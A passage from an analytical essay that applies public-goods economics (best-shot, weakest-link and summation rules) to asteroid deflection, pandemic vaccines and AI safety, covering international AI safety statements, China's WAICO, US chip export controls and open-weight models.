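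A better test is whether other countries stop paying once one has a method that works, and so far they haven't. They may keep paying because missions can fail. If each mission independently has a 70% chance of success, a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 91%. Countries may also want the engineering experience, or may not want to depend on the United States. A real threat in 2025 showed why they might worry about that dependence.

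Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. A month later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, announced that the asteroid had a more than 1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Telescopes around the world kept tracking the asteroid, and within a week their observations had brought the estimate close to zero. Space agencies had begun to discuss possible responses through a joint advisory group, but nobody had to decide on a mission.

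The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten the whole world. Its possible impact sites lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, well away from the United States. If the United States had deflected it, it would have paid to protect countries that mostly couldn't do so themselves, while not being in danger itself. It might well have acted anyway, but we can't conclude that from the best-shot rule alone.

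A mission to save one country could also endanger another, because a push that is too weak moves the point of impact along the band instead of off the planet. Governments might object to the method, especially if it involved a nuclear explosion, or worry that a state able to push asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. The joint advisory group can recommend a mission but cannot authorise or forbid one. Because a single country can provide the good alone under the best-shot rule, it can also act without other countries' consent.

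Finding and tracking asteroids is a different good from deflecting them. Tracking is closer to summation, as when observations from many telescopes together made the orbit of 2024 YR4 more certain. Tracking was enough in that case, and no deflection was needed.

### Vaccines: discovery and distribution

A pandemic vaccine also combines two goods, but in sequence. First, somebody has to discover a vaccine that works. Discovery is roughly best-shot, because the formula is non-rival and everyone can use the best one. Then people have to receive doses, which are private goods. Vaccination also protects others to the extent that it slows the spread of the disease, so the second stage depends on how many people get a dose and where they live.

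With COVID-19, the first stage went very well. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Several vaccines succeeded, and the extra ones were useful because no single manufacturer could have supplied the world. The second stage went much worse. By the end of 2021, around three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich governments had reserved much of the early supply. India, whose largest manufacturer was a main supplier to the international scheme for poorer countries, halted exports for months in 2021 during a severe outbreak at home. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that too many countries had to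 wait while others got far more than they needed.

Barrett's distinction between control and eradication helps explain why rich countries did less for vaccine distribution than their own interests might seem to require. Paying for smallpox vaccination abroad eventually allowed them to stop vaccinating at home. Nobody expected to eradicate COVID-19, so there was no such saving. Fewer infections abroad might have meant fewer new variants, but that benefit was uncertain and shared with everyone, while a dose used at home protected a voter immediately.

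WHO's member states tried to settle distribution in advance with the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty they adopted on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest part to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains that in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their output as they produced it. Under Article 12 of the treaty, they would donate at least half of that share, and WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

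This exchange gives countries without a vaccine industry something to bargain with. A manufacturer needs samples early, and the country where an outbreak begins may be the only one that has them. But that country loses its leverage once it has shared them, so it wants a firm promise of vaccines first. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to WHO because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that it couldn't afford. This kind of bargaining is dangerous because withholding samples can delay the discovery on which everyone depends.

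The annex is still unfinished. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and according to Gazeta News the talks have stalled over the conflicting interests of developing countries, the United States and rich European states. Another round ended in Geneva on 13 November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says governments now aim to have the text ready for the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2027. Until the Assembly adopts the annex, no country can sign the agreement, and no manufacturer has to set aside doses under it.

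## Which good is AI safety?

People use "AI safety" to mean several different goods: a world without an AI catastrophe, knowledge of how to make AI systems safe, the standards and public bodies that keep developers in check, and people's continuing control over their own lives. These differ at least as much as finding an asteroid differs from deflecting it, or discovering a vaccine from distributing it. Whether AI safety is a public good depends on which of these a speaker means.

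### Four candidates and what goes into them

The table applies the two tests for a public good to each candidate, and to the inputs that all four need.

| Candidate | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | No | No, if the catastrophe would be global |
| Knowledge of how to make AI safe | No | Yes, by secrecy or patents |
| Standards and governance capacity | Written rules: no. Inspectors' time: yes | Published rules: hardly. Expertise: yes |
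| Human agency | Mostly no | Often, since states protect it country by country |
| Chips, money and skilled staff | Yes | Yes |

Only the first candidate, a lower chance of global catastrophe, clearly passes both tests. If the chance falls, it falls for everyone, including people who have never heard of the effort. But this is only part of what people call AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues also include biased systems and privacy violations, and a company can sell good privacy protection to some customers and withhold it from the rest.

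Knowledge about AI safety consists of an understanding of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and expertise in making them safe. Both kinds are non-rival but excludable. Blomquist and colleagues expect any exclusion to be temporary, because researchers in the field have traditionally posted their papers and code for anyone to use. But companies can abandon this custom, and governments may want to keep a result secret, especially because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable.

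Standards and governance capacity are only partly public goods. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology argued at a July 2024 forum in Shanghai, held by the social enterprise Concordia AI, that independent testers provide a public good because they can lower the industry's safety costs. This is true of their methods. Singapore, for example, shares its AI Verify testing toolkit as open-source software, so one company can use it without leaving less for others. But testers' time is not a public good, because a week spent examining one developer's system can't be spent on another's.

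Governments can pool such capacity without opening it to everyone. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with offices from nine countries and the European Commission, but not China. Everyone has access to what the members publish, but anything they share only with one another is a club good.

Human agency is harder to classify. If humanity lost control to AI systems, everyone would lose it, so preserving agency in this sense is the same good as avoiding a catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues also include freedom from automated oppression and algorithmic discrimination in human agency, and argue that nobody can be excluded from autonomy once it is protected. This claim is too strong, because a law against automated discrimination in one country does not protect people in another, and a government can protect most of its citizens while using AI to monitor a minority.

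The last row of the table is consistent with the first. A lighthouse keeper burns oil that nobody else can then use, but the light reaches every ship. Similarly, a safety team uses chips and researchers that others could have used, but everyone benefits if its work prevents a catastrophe. A country without chips or specialists can share in that benefit but may be unable to help produce it, even if it wants to.

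### Supplying something and abstaining from something

A developer can contribute to safety by supplying something, such as a research result, or by abstaining from something, such as releasing a system it can't control. Blomquist and colleagues list, for each candidate good, what people need access to and what they need freedom from. Under technical safety, the first list includes testing frameworks and the second includes uncontrolled AI systems. But the world could be free of uncontrolled systems either because somebody has worked out how to control them or because nobody builds them.

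The difference matters for the combining rule, and so does the unit in which we measure a contribution. Suppose we score three developers for recklessness on a scale from 0 to 10, and they score 2, 3 and 9. Suppose also that the most reckless developer alone determines how much danger the world is in. The danger is then the largest of the three scores, 9, which is the best-shot formula. Now score the same developers for care, defined as 10 minus recklessness. They get 8, 7 and 1. The world's safety, measured the same way, is 10 − 9 = 1, which is the smallest of the three, as in the weakest-link formula. In general,

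10 − max(r₁, r₂, r₃) = min(10 − r₁, 10 − r₂, 10 − r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the recklessness scores. The facts about the developers are the same in both cases. Only the direction of the scale has changed, and that turns the largest contribution into the smallest. Summation is the exception: total recklessness is 14, total care is 16, and both are plain totals.

Smallpox and biodiversity illustrate the same reversal. One refuge can be enough to save a species, but smallpox could also have survived in a single refuge, so every country had to eliminate the disease.

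Measuring recklessness instead of care changes nobody's incentives, but it can mislead. Someone who hears that the largest contribution determines the danger might conclude that one careful developer is enough, when in this example all three have to be careful. Measuring every contribution so that a larger one increases the good, which here means measuring care, avoids this confusion.

An additional developer helps when safety depends on a discovery that only one developer needs to make, but hurts when it depends on every developer's restraint. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 20% chance of discovering a method that makes AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and a sixth developer would raise it to 74%. If each instead has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 33%, and a sixth developer would lower it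 to 26%.

Research and restraint also differ in practice. A rich state can pay for research on everyone's behalf, but it can't abstain on another state's behalf. Donors could help eliminate smallpox in Ethiopia by sending helicopters, but to make a foreign laboratory hold back, they would have to persuade, pay or threaten the people in charge of it. A country that contributes nothing to research leaves existing knowledge intact, whereas breaking a shared restraint may destroy the good for everyone. Compliance is also harder to prove than a research result, which others can inspect, because a state that claims to be abstaining has to show that it isn't running a forbidden project anywhere.

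Many decisions combine the two. A developer that delays a release by two months to test the system both abstains from releasing it during that time and produces test results, which it may or may not share.

### What the founding statements name

Three documents from 2024 did much to bring the phrase "global public good" into discussions of AI. The earliest is *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a working report by Wang, Jia, Zhao and others, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats the capacity to govern AI as the public good, because countries can learn from each other's policies and share frameworks without using them up, as they do in nuclear safety and aviation. The report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, so its subject is broader than catastrophe.

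The second document, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the third meeting took place in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. The participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. The statement argues that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

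Blomquist and colleagues take this statement to mean that safety protocols and verification mechanisms are the public good. The scientists do recommend such measures, but their argument is about avoiding a catastrophe, and it works only for that outcome. If a risk threatens everyone, nobody can be excluded from the benefit of removing it. But the inventor of a protocol can exclude others from using it, since they may patent it or keep it secret.

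The Venice recommendations involve both supplying and abstaining. The scientists want governments and philanthropists to supply knowledge by paying for independent research through global funds. In the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. The version reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets a target of one third. In the longer term, the scientists want an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, which would require abstention. They also propose an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, such as registering models, and suggest making access to markets conditional on compliance. The statement calls both the research and the restraint a global public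 good, although the research funds can succeed with a few generous donors and the regime could fail because of one determined state.

The third document, the Manhattan Declaration, was sponsored by Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reports that 21 experts signed it on 22 September 2024. The Institute for Advanced Study's text, *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), uses the phrase "public good" only once, in a point headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". That point is about AI systems that benefit humanity and help with goals such as better health and education, so the good is AI itself. GZERO Media reads it the same way in its title, *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Blomquist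 and colleagues say instead that the declaration treats scientific knowledge as the public good. The signatories do call for open science and a shared understanding of AI's risks, but they do not call either a public good.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that a United Nations advisory body published the same month, more clearly identifies knowledge as the good. Blomquist and colleagues quote its argument that pooling scientific knowledge would allow "joint investment in a global public good".

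Within two weeks, Bengio therefore took part in one statement about AI safety as a public good and another about AI itself as one. Someone can consistently want both, but agreement on the phrase is only weak evidence that people agree on what to provide. Even Gardels, who edits *Noema* magazine and co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, uses both ideas. The title of his piece refers to AI safety, but he describes the scientists' consensus as common ground for regulating AI itself as a global public good.

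### Three layers and three combining rules

In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and other countries, published their analysis of these statements. They describe three layers of goods, and don't think AI needs a single equivalent of "clean air".

The technical layer consists of the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, and tools such as open-source tests. People have to build and maintain these, unlike a stable climate. The second layer is knowledge. The paper leaves open whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or only a means of providing safety, as medical knowledge is a means of providing health. The institutional layer consists of frameworks for governing AI and the capacity to use them, such as procedures for responding to incidents. Organisations everywhere can adopt the same procedure,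 but the experts who can make it work are scarce.

This partly separates a good from its inputs, and it explains why a country might want a safer world and still keep a safety tool to itself. But the layers don't consistently separate outcomes from means, since the technical layer contains both the safety of systems and the tests that help achieve it. The paper also argues that safety measures naturally protect people beyond the place that introduced them. When a developer applies these measures to its systems, people elsewhere are safer from those systems, but other developers' systems are no safer unless those developers apply the measures too.

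The paper then matches tasks in AI safety to three combining rules, with one short paragraph for each.

**Aggregate efforts.** The example is jointly developing standards for assessing safety. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. They warn of "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with looser rules. But this warning undermines the classification. If contributions simply add up, a country that stays out withholds only its own. If developers can move there from everywhere else, it also undoes some of the other countries' work, which brings the good closer to weakest-link. Countries' contributions may combine differently when they write a standard than when they have to enforce it.

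**Weakest link.** The paper recommends basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much like monitoring for infectious disease, because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for all. But besides a risk that could spread from anywhere, the weakest-link rule requires two conditions that the paper does not argue for. The least careful developer must be able to cause about as much harm as any other, even with far fewer chips and a much weaker system. The rest of the world must also have no way to protect itself separately, like the dyke Brooks's islanders built on the inland side.

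**Single best-shot.** The examples are fundamental advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers specified) and robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile conditions). Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on a few such problems and making sure that the solutions reach everyone. Distributing them is a separate good. As with vaccines, one success may be enough for the discovery, but its use depends on many people who may find it expensive or inconvenient.

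The authors support none of the three assignments with a formal model or evidence about AI developers, and they don't discuss threshold goods. They present the paper as a research agenda, so the assignments are best read as hypotheses. One has to know which rule applies before following the authors' advice to match the remedy to the problem. They point out that a treaty is unnecessary for something one organisation can do alone, and that pressure on individual companies won't solve a problem that needs international agreement.

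### Does the framing do more harm than good?

The main argument for calling AI safety a public good is that companies left to themselves will probably provide too little of it, which gives governments a reason to spend money and cooperate. Blomquist and colleagues take several objections to the framing seriously.

One worry about calling AI safety a global public good is that it spreads responsibility too widely. A few companies and states develop the most advanced systems, and they may find it easier to avoid blame if safety is everyone's concern. Gardels thinks commercial and national-security pressure has shifted control over AI to the "most ambitious and least cautious", which would make this worry more pressing.

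The objection confuses who benefits from a good with who has a duty to provide it. Clean air is a public good, but a factory that pollutes it is still liable. When the contribution is restraint, the duty falls mostly on those in a position to be reckless. The Venice statement, for example, requires frontier developers to show the authorities that their systems won't cross agreed red lines, and to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the design is safe. A more recent World Internet Conference report, described in China Daily (2025), also calls for both a global safety system centred on the UN and clearer responsibilities and accountabilities.

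Blomquist and colleagues add that safety rules often start locally. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, the United States improved its own rules before it contributed to international standards. Starting at home leaves it clear who is responsible. Still, calling AI safety a global public good could have political effects that the definition doesn't justify. The paper lists how governments and companies will react to the framing as an open question, and raises the possibility that companies will invest less in safety research if others expect them to give the results away.

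A second objection is that the public-good framing treats injustice as a market failure. Blomquist and colleagues cite Nivedita Saksena's 2021 critique of the same framing for COVID-19 vaccines. According to this critique, the framing reduces the state's role to correcting markets where private incentives fall short, and draws attention away from why some people lack access. A rights-based framing would start from what each person is entitled to.

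This objection is stronger than the first. The test for whether a public good is worth producing adds up what its users would pay, and poor people can pay less. If someone in a rich country would give $100 to remove a small risk of death and someone in a poor country could spare only $1, the test counts the first person's safety a hundred times as much. Economists can give extra weight to poor people's dollars, but choosing the weights requires a judgement about justice that the theory of public goods doesn't supply.

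How much distribution matters depends on which good AI safety is taken to be. Nobody can reserve the absence of a global catastrophe for the rich, so the main question of justice for that good is who pays. For access to chips, training and expertise, who gets the good is a question from the start. Developing countries also worry that safety rules will slow their growth, a concern that in climate talks led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics reply that safe AI would eventually make every economy richer. Blomquist and colleagues answer that governments can't ignore present inequalities because of a promise of future abundance, particularly if they have no say in the rules.

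The third objection is that powerful states can use the language of public goods to present their own interests as everybody's. Chinese writers apply the term freely to China's policies. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, an article on China's programme for governing AI safety worldwide, include a growing supply of "AI safety public goods" among the country's activities. Jiang, in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, discusses the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, under the heading "Providing public good". East View Press' *2024 World AI Conference governing AI for good and for all* describes China's governance initiative as an important public good that the country offers the world. Anyone can read and use a diplomatic initiative, as they can any published speech, but it is a safety good only if it makes somebody safer.

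The worry extends beyond China. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power could supply standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. The Venice proposal to make market access depend on compliance would give the most influence to the states with the largest markets.

A state can provide a public good out of self-interest, though. The United States benefited from smallpox eradication, but so did everyone else. Whether a contribution is public depends on what the state provides and whether others can use it without the state's continuing permission. An open-source testing toolkit qualifies because a government can't easily take back code it has released. Access to a state's chips or experts doesn't, because the state can withdraw it in a dispute.

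## What do governments mean when they call AI itself a public good?

The scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good, but governments often use the phrase for AI itself. They may be describing AI systems as non-rival and non-excludable, or demanding that everyone have access to AI whatever its properties. These two claims and the claim about safety each imply different government spending.

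| Claim | What governments would pay for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a public good | Building AI systems, because companies would build too few | Taxpayers, who would fund the developers |
| AI ought to be available to everyone | Computing power, training and open models for those who lack them | States and companies that have AI, which would share it and stop blocking others |
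| AI safety is a public good | Safety research, testing and monitoring | Developers, who would take precautions and hold back some systems |

As a description of AI, "public good" doesn't fit how companies behave. Private firms supply too little of a public good because they can't make its users pay. AI companies can charge their users, and they have built a large industry by doing so. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) and also speaks of making AI "an international public good that benefits all".

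Governments can be right to demand access to AI even if they are wrong to call it a public good. They provide schooling and vaccinations free, although a classroom has a limited number of seats and a clinic can turn people away. Richard Musgrave called these merit goods, meaning goods that a society thinks people should have whether or not they can pay. The demand for access makes sense only because AI is excludable, meaning that people can be shut out of using it.

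Blomquist and colleagues blur this distinction when they compare possible public goods. They list "basic AI capabilities available to all" and openly accessible resources as signs that infrastructure for developing AI is non-excludable. Neither exists yet, and advocates of access want to bring both about.

### Access in the United Nations texts

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which a UN advisory body described pooled scientific knowledge as a public good, also addresses access. Blomquist and colleagues think it takes perhaps the broadest view of any statement so far, because it treats institutional capacity and development infrastructure as public goods too. The advisory body proposed a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills, but cautioned that the fund could not guarantee a level of computing power that even the richest countries and companies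 struggle to obtain. The warning is sensible because computing power is a rival good, and it shows that the experts did not assume AI would spread by itself.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, comes closer to calling AI itself a public good. It counts open AI models among "digital public goods", together with open-source software, open data and open standards, so a company's paid chatbot doesn't qualify. A model that anyone can download may qualify, but it must comply with privacy and other applicable laws and "do no harm". The harm condition is difficult to apply because a developer that publishes a model can't know what every future user will do with it.

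The UN has since worked on both knowledge and access. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists a General Assembly resolution that creates an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Neither requires companies to share models or states to export chips.

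### The Chinese term

Translators render the Chinese term 国际公共产品 (*guoji gonggong chanpin*), literally "international public product", as "international public good". The translation is accurate, since Chinese economists also use *gonggong chanpin* for Samuelson's concept. In diplomacy, however, the term usually means something that a state, most often China, provides for other countries. Officials use it mainly to draw attention to who provided the good, rather than to whether it is non-rival and non-excludable, as economists require. Their usage is closer to that of the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued that the world economy needs a leading power to supply such things as open markets and emergency loans.

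In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference (2026) in Shanghai, for example, Xi Jinping said China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He listed five, none of which is an AI system: his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a UN resolution on capacity-building, an action plan, a further cooperation initiative and a new international organisation.

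Xi then promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and said that China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system. A training place is a private good, because only one person can fill it. MAZU is partly a public good. Another country could use the software without leaving less for the other 30, but China decides who gets it. Once a government has the system, its storm warnings are a public good for everyone in the storm's path.

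Chinese planners also use the term for goods meant for a particular group of countries. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Johanna Costigan quotes the phrase "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South" from a Chinese government plan. In economics, a global public good can't be provided to only one group of countries, because the others would benefit from it too.

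Chinese texts are inconsistent about whether AI itself is the public good. The 2023 Initiative demands access to AI. It calls for equal rights to develop and use the technology, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 goes further and says AI can be an international public good for humanity, which leaves room for policy to make it one.

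In remarks to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea (2025), Xi said he hoped the new organisation would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. In this wording, the public goods are what the organisation produces. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported the same speech as a proposal to make AI itself a public good for the international community. Readers who saw only the press reports would have thought Xi was promising more than he does in the official English text.

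A year later, in his address to the same forum in Shenzhen (2026), Xi described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth but did not mention public goods or the new organisation. One short speech at an economic summit is weak evidence of a change in policy, but it suggests that China uses the phrase more when appealing to developing countries than when meeting with the United States.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

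Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation, known as WAICO, at the conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). He warned in the same speech that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. No country formally announced that it would join for a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Most of the founders are Asian (12) or African (10), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed.

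SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that eight more countries acceded shortly afterwards. In August, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and it was to have its permanent headquarters in Shanghai. It is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

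Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement commits WAICO to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which covers both access and safety. Whether WAICO provides public goods will depend on whether it publishes its standards and safety tests or reserves its help for members. Kendra Schaefer, a DigiChina specialist, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She won't be convinced it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signs on.

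### Weights, chips and services

Of the several parts of an AI system, only the model's weights come close to being a public good. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them as a file that anyone can download. One user's copy leaves no less for the next user, and once many people have copies, the developer can't take them back. The developer can attach conditions to the licence, but these are hard to enforce against someone in another country. Before publication, the developer can exclude everybody by keeping the file secret.

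Computing power is rival. Suppose ten countries each download the same model and share a public data centre with 1,000 chips, an average of 100 each. If an eleventh country joins, every country still has the whole model, but the average share of chips falls to about 91. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest need many specialised chips. Large open-weight models are therefore free to download, but few people have the hardware to run them.

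Access to an AI model through a company's service is excludable because the company runs the model on its own machines and can charge for each use, refuse a customer or leave out a whole country. It is also partly rival because one customer's requests slow down another's at busy times.

Open weights can also bring their provider private benefits, which makes them an impure public good. Schaefer argues that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China an opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology, particularly while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Although nobody can take away the model file, a ministry that has built its services around one family of models will want the next version, technical support and chips that run it well, all of which a supplier can withhold.

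The supply of future open models is also uncertain. Schaefer notes that training costs push Chinese companies towards closed models that they can charge for, and that publishing models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful. She thinks Xi's speech shows that China isn't ready to give up open source yet. Rebecca Arcesati, another of the specialists, points to media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open models. She can't tell whether the discussion of restrictions comes from concern about safety or from fear of leaking technology.

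### Exclusion on purpose

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the restrictions to rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant shift, because the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was a service, which export controls didn't cover.

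Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

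Denying someone computing power takes work, even though it is a highly excludable good. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and a data centre that won't provide this information risks losing its own supply. The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because the bureau thinks that chips sent there may end up elsewhere. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO.

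Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in their report that such controls have not effectively limited the spread of AI and may weaken the technological lead of the countries that impose them. They also argue that the controls reduce opportunities for international cooperation and make states less willing to work together on safety. If controls fail to limit the spread of AI, they can't be excluding people very successfully, but they may still raise costs and cause resentment, so a country could lose goodwill without gaining much security.

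### The case for equal access

The economic argument for wide access rests on non-rivalry. Suppose an AI tool is worth $10 a month to a rural clinic and costs the developer $1 a month to provide. If the price is $30, the clinic goes without, although it could have covered the cost, and nobody gains from its exclusion. Excluding users from downloadable weights is even more wasteful, because another download costs the developer almost nothing. The objection is that somebody has to pay for training the next model. Lower prices for poor countries, or public money for open models, would partly meet this objection, but requiring developers to give everything away would strengthen it.

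Another argument is political. Guterres said at WAICO's launch that a technology that will shape everyone's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Most countries have no frontier developer and bear the consequences of decisions made elsewhere. Costigan thinks China's offers to protect developing countries from exclusion probably matter more to those countries' leaders than policymakers in Washington realize. But she doubts that China would put equality before its own political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own government data and minority languages.

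### Why the United States objects

American officials object more to global governance of AI than to the spread of AI. Washington, like Beijing, wants other countries to use its systems. BIS describes the United States as committed to "the global adoption of American technology", and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open-weight models for the same reason. The plan also criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of what his administration calls "super intelligence".

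The best argument for this position is that the benefits of AI depend on developers who can experiment quickly, and a global body could slow them down without making anyone safer. Governments that have no developers of their own would lose little from a bad rule, and a rule that many states have negotiated is hard to change when the technology changes. Governments that want to monitor their citizens would also help write the standards. These objections are strong against a world regulator but weaker against a scientific panel or a fund for training, which can't forbid a company to do anything.

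Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds a security argument. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and even if he is right, a lead doesn't automatically protect other countries. Everyone is safer if an American developer repairs a flaw in software used worldwide, but if it provides the defence only to American customers, everyone else is as exposed as before.

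Washington is more willing to discuss safety with Beijing one-on-one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent's aims for the next round in Shenzhen included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, four days after BIS announced its new rule. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough.

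Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". So at the end of 2026, the United States is talking to China about safety while tightening the exclusion that China objects to.

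### When a published model is dangerous

The properties that make open weights a public good become a problem if a model can do serious harm. Nobody can exclude criminals from a file that anyone can download, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later.

Openness has some advantages for safety. Independent researchers can examine an open model without asking its developer's permission, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Open models have also tended to trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. These advantages are substantial for a model that helps people write software, but much smaller for one that would help them make a biological weapon, because defenders can't repair the human body as quickly as they can repair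 a computer program.

Contributions to access and to restraint also combine differently. Open models are roughly a best-shot good because users who can run any of them mostly want the best one, so a single developer that releases its model openly can supply the world. A single developer can also make a dangerous capability available to everyone, so keeping that capability out of circulation is a weakest-link good.

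## Is the world only as safe as its least careful developer?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects nobody if another developer publishes an equally dangerous one. The weakest-link argument extends this reasoning to AI catastrophes in general: if any one developer's system could cause a global catastrophe, other developers' caution does not prevent it, and the world is only as safe as its least careful developer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's main safety policy, argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that halting the race to build AI far more capable than people would require coordination among all relevant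 companies and governments.

The argument needs three conditions:

- The careless developer has a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- The harm spreads across borders.
- Nobody else can defend against it.

If any of these fails, the least careful developer no longer determines everyone's safety.

### Minimum or product

Even when all three conditions hold, the minimum is often the wrong formula. Suppose developers A and B each have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and C has an 80% chance. If the three risks are independent, the world's chance of avoiding one is the product, 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 78.4%. The weakest-link rule gives 80% because it leaves out the risks from A and B.

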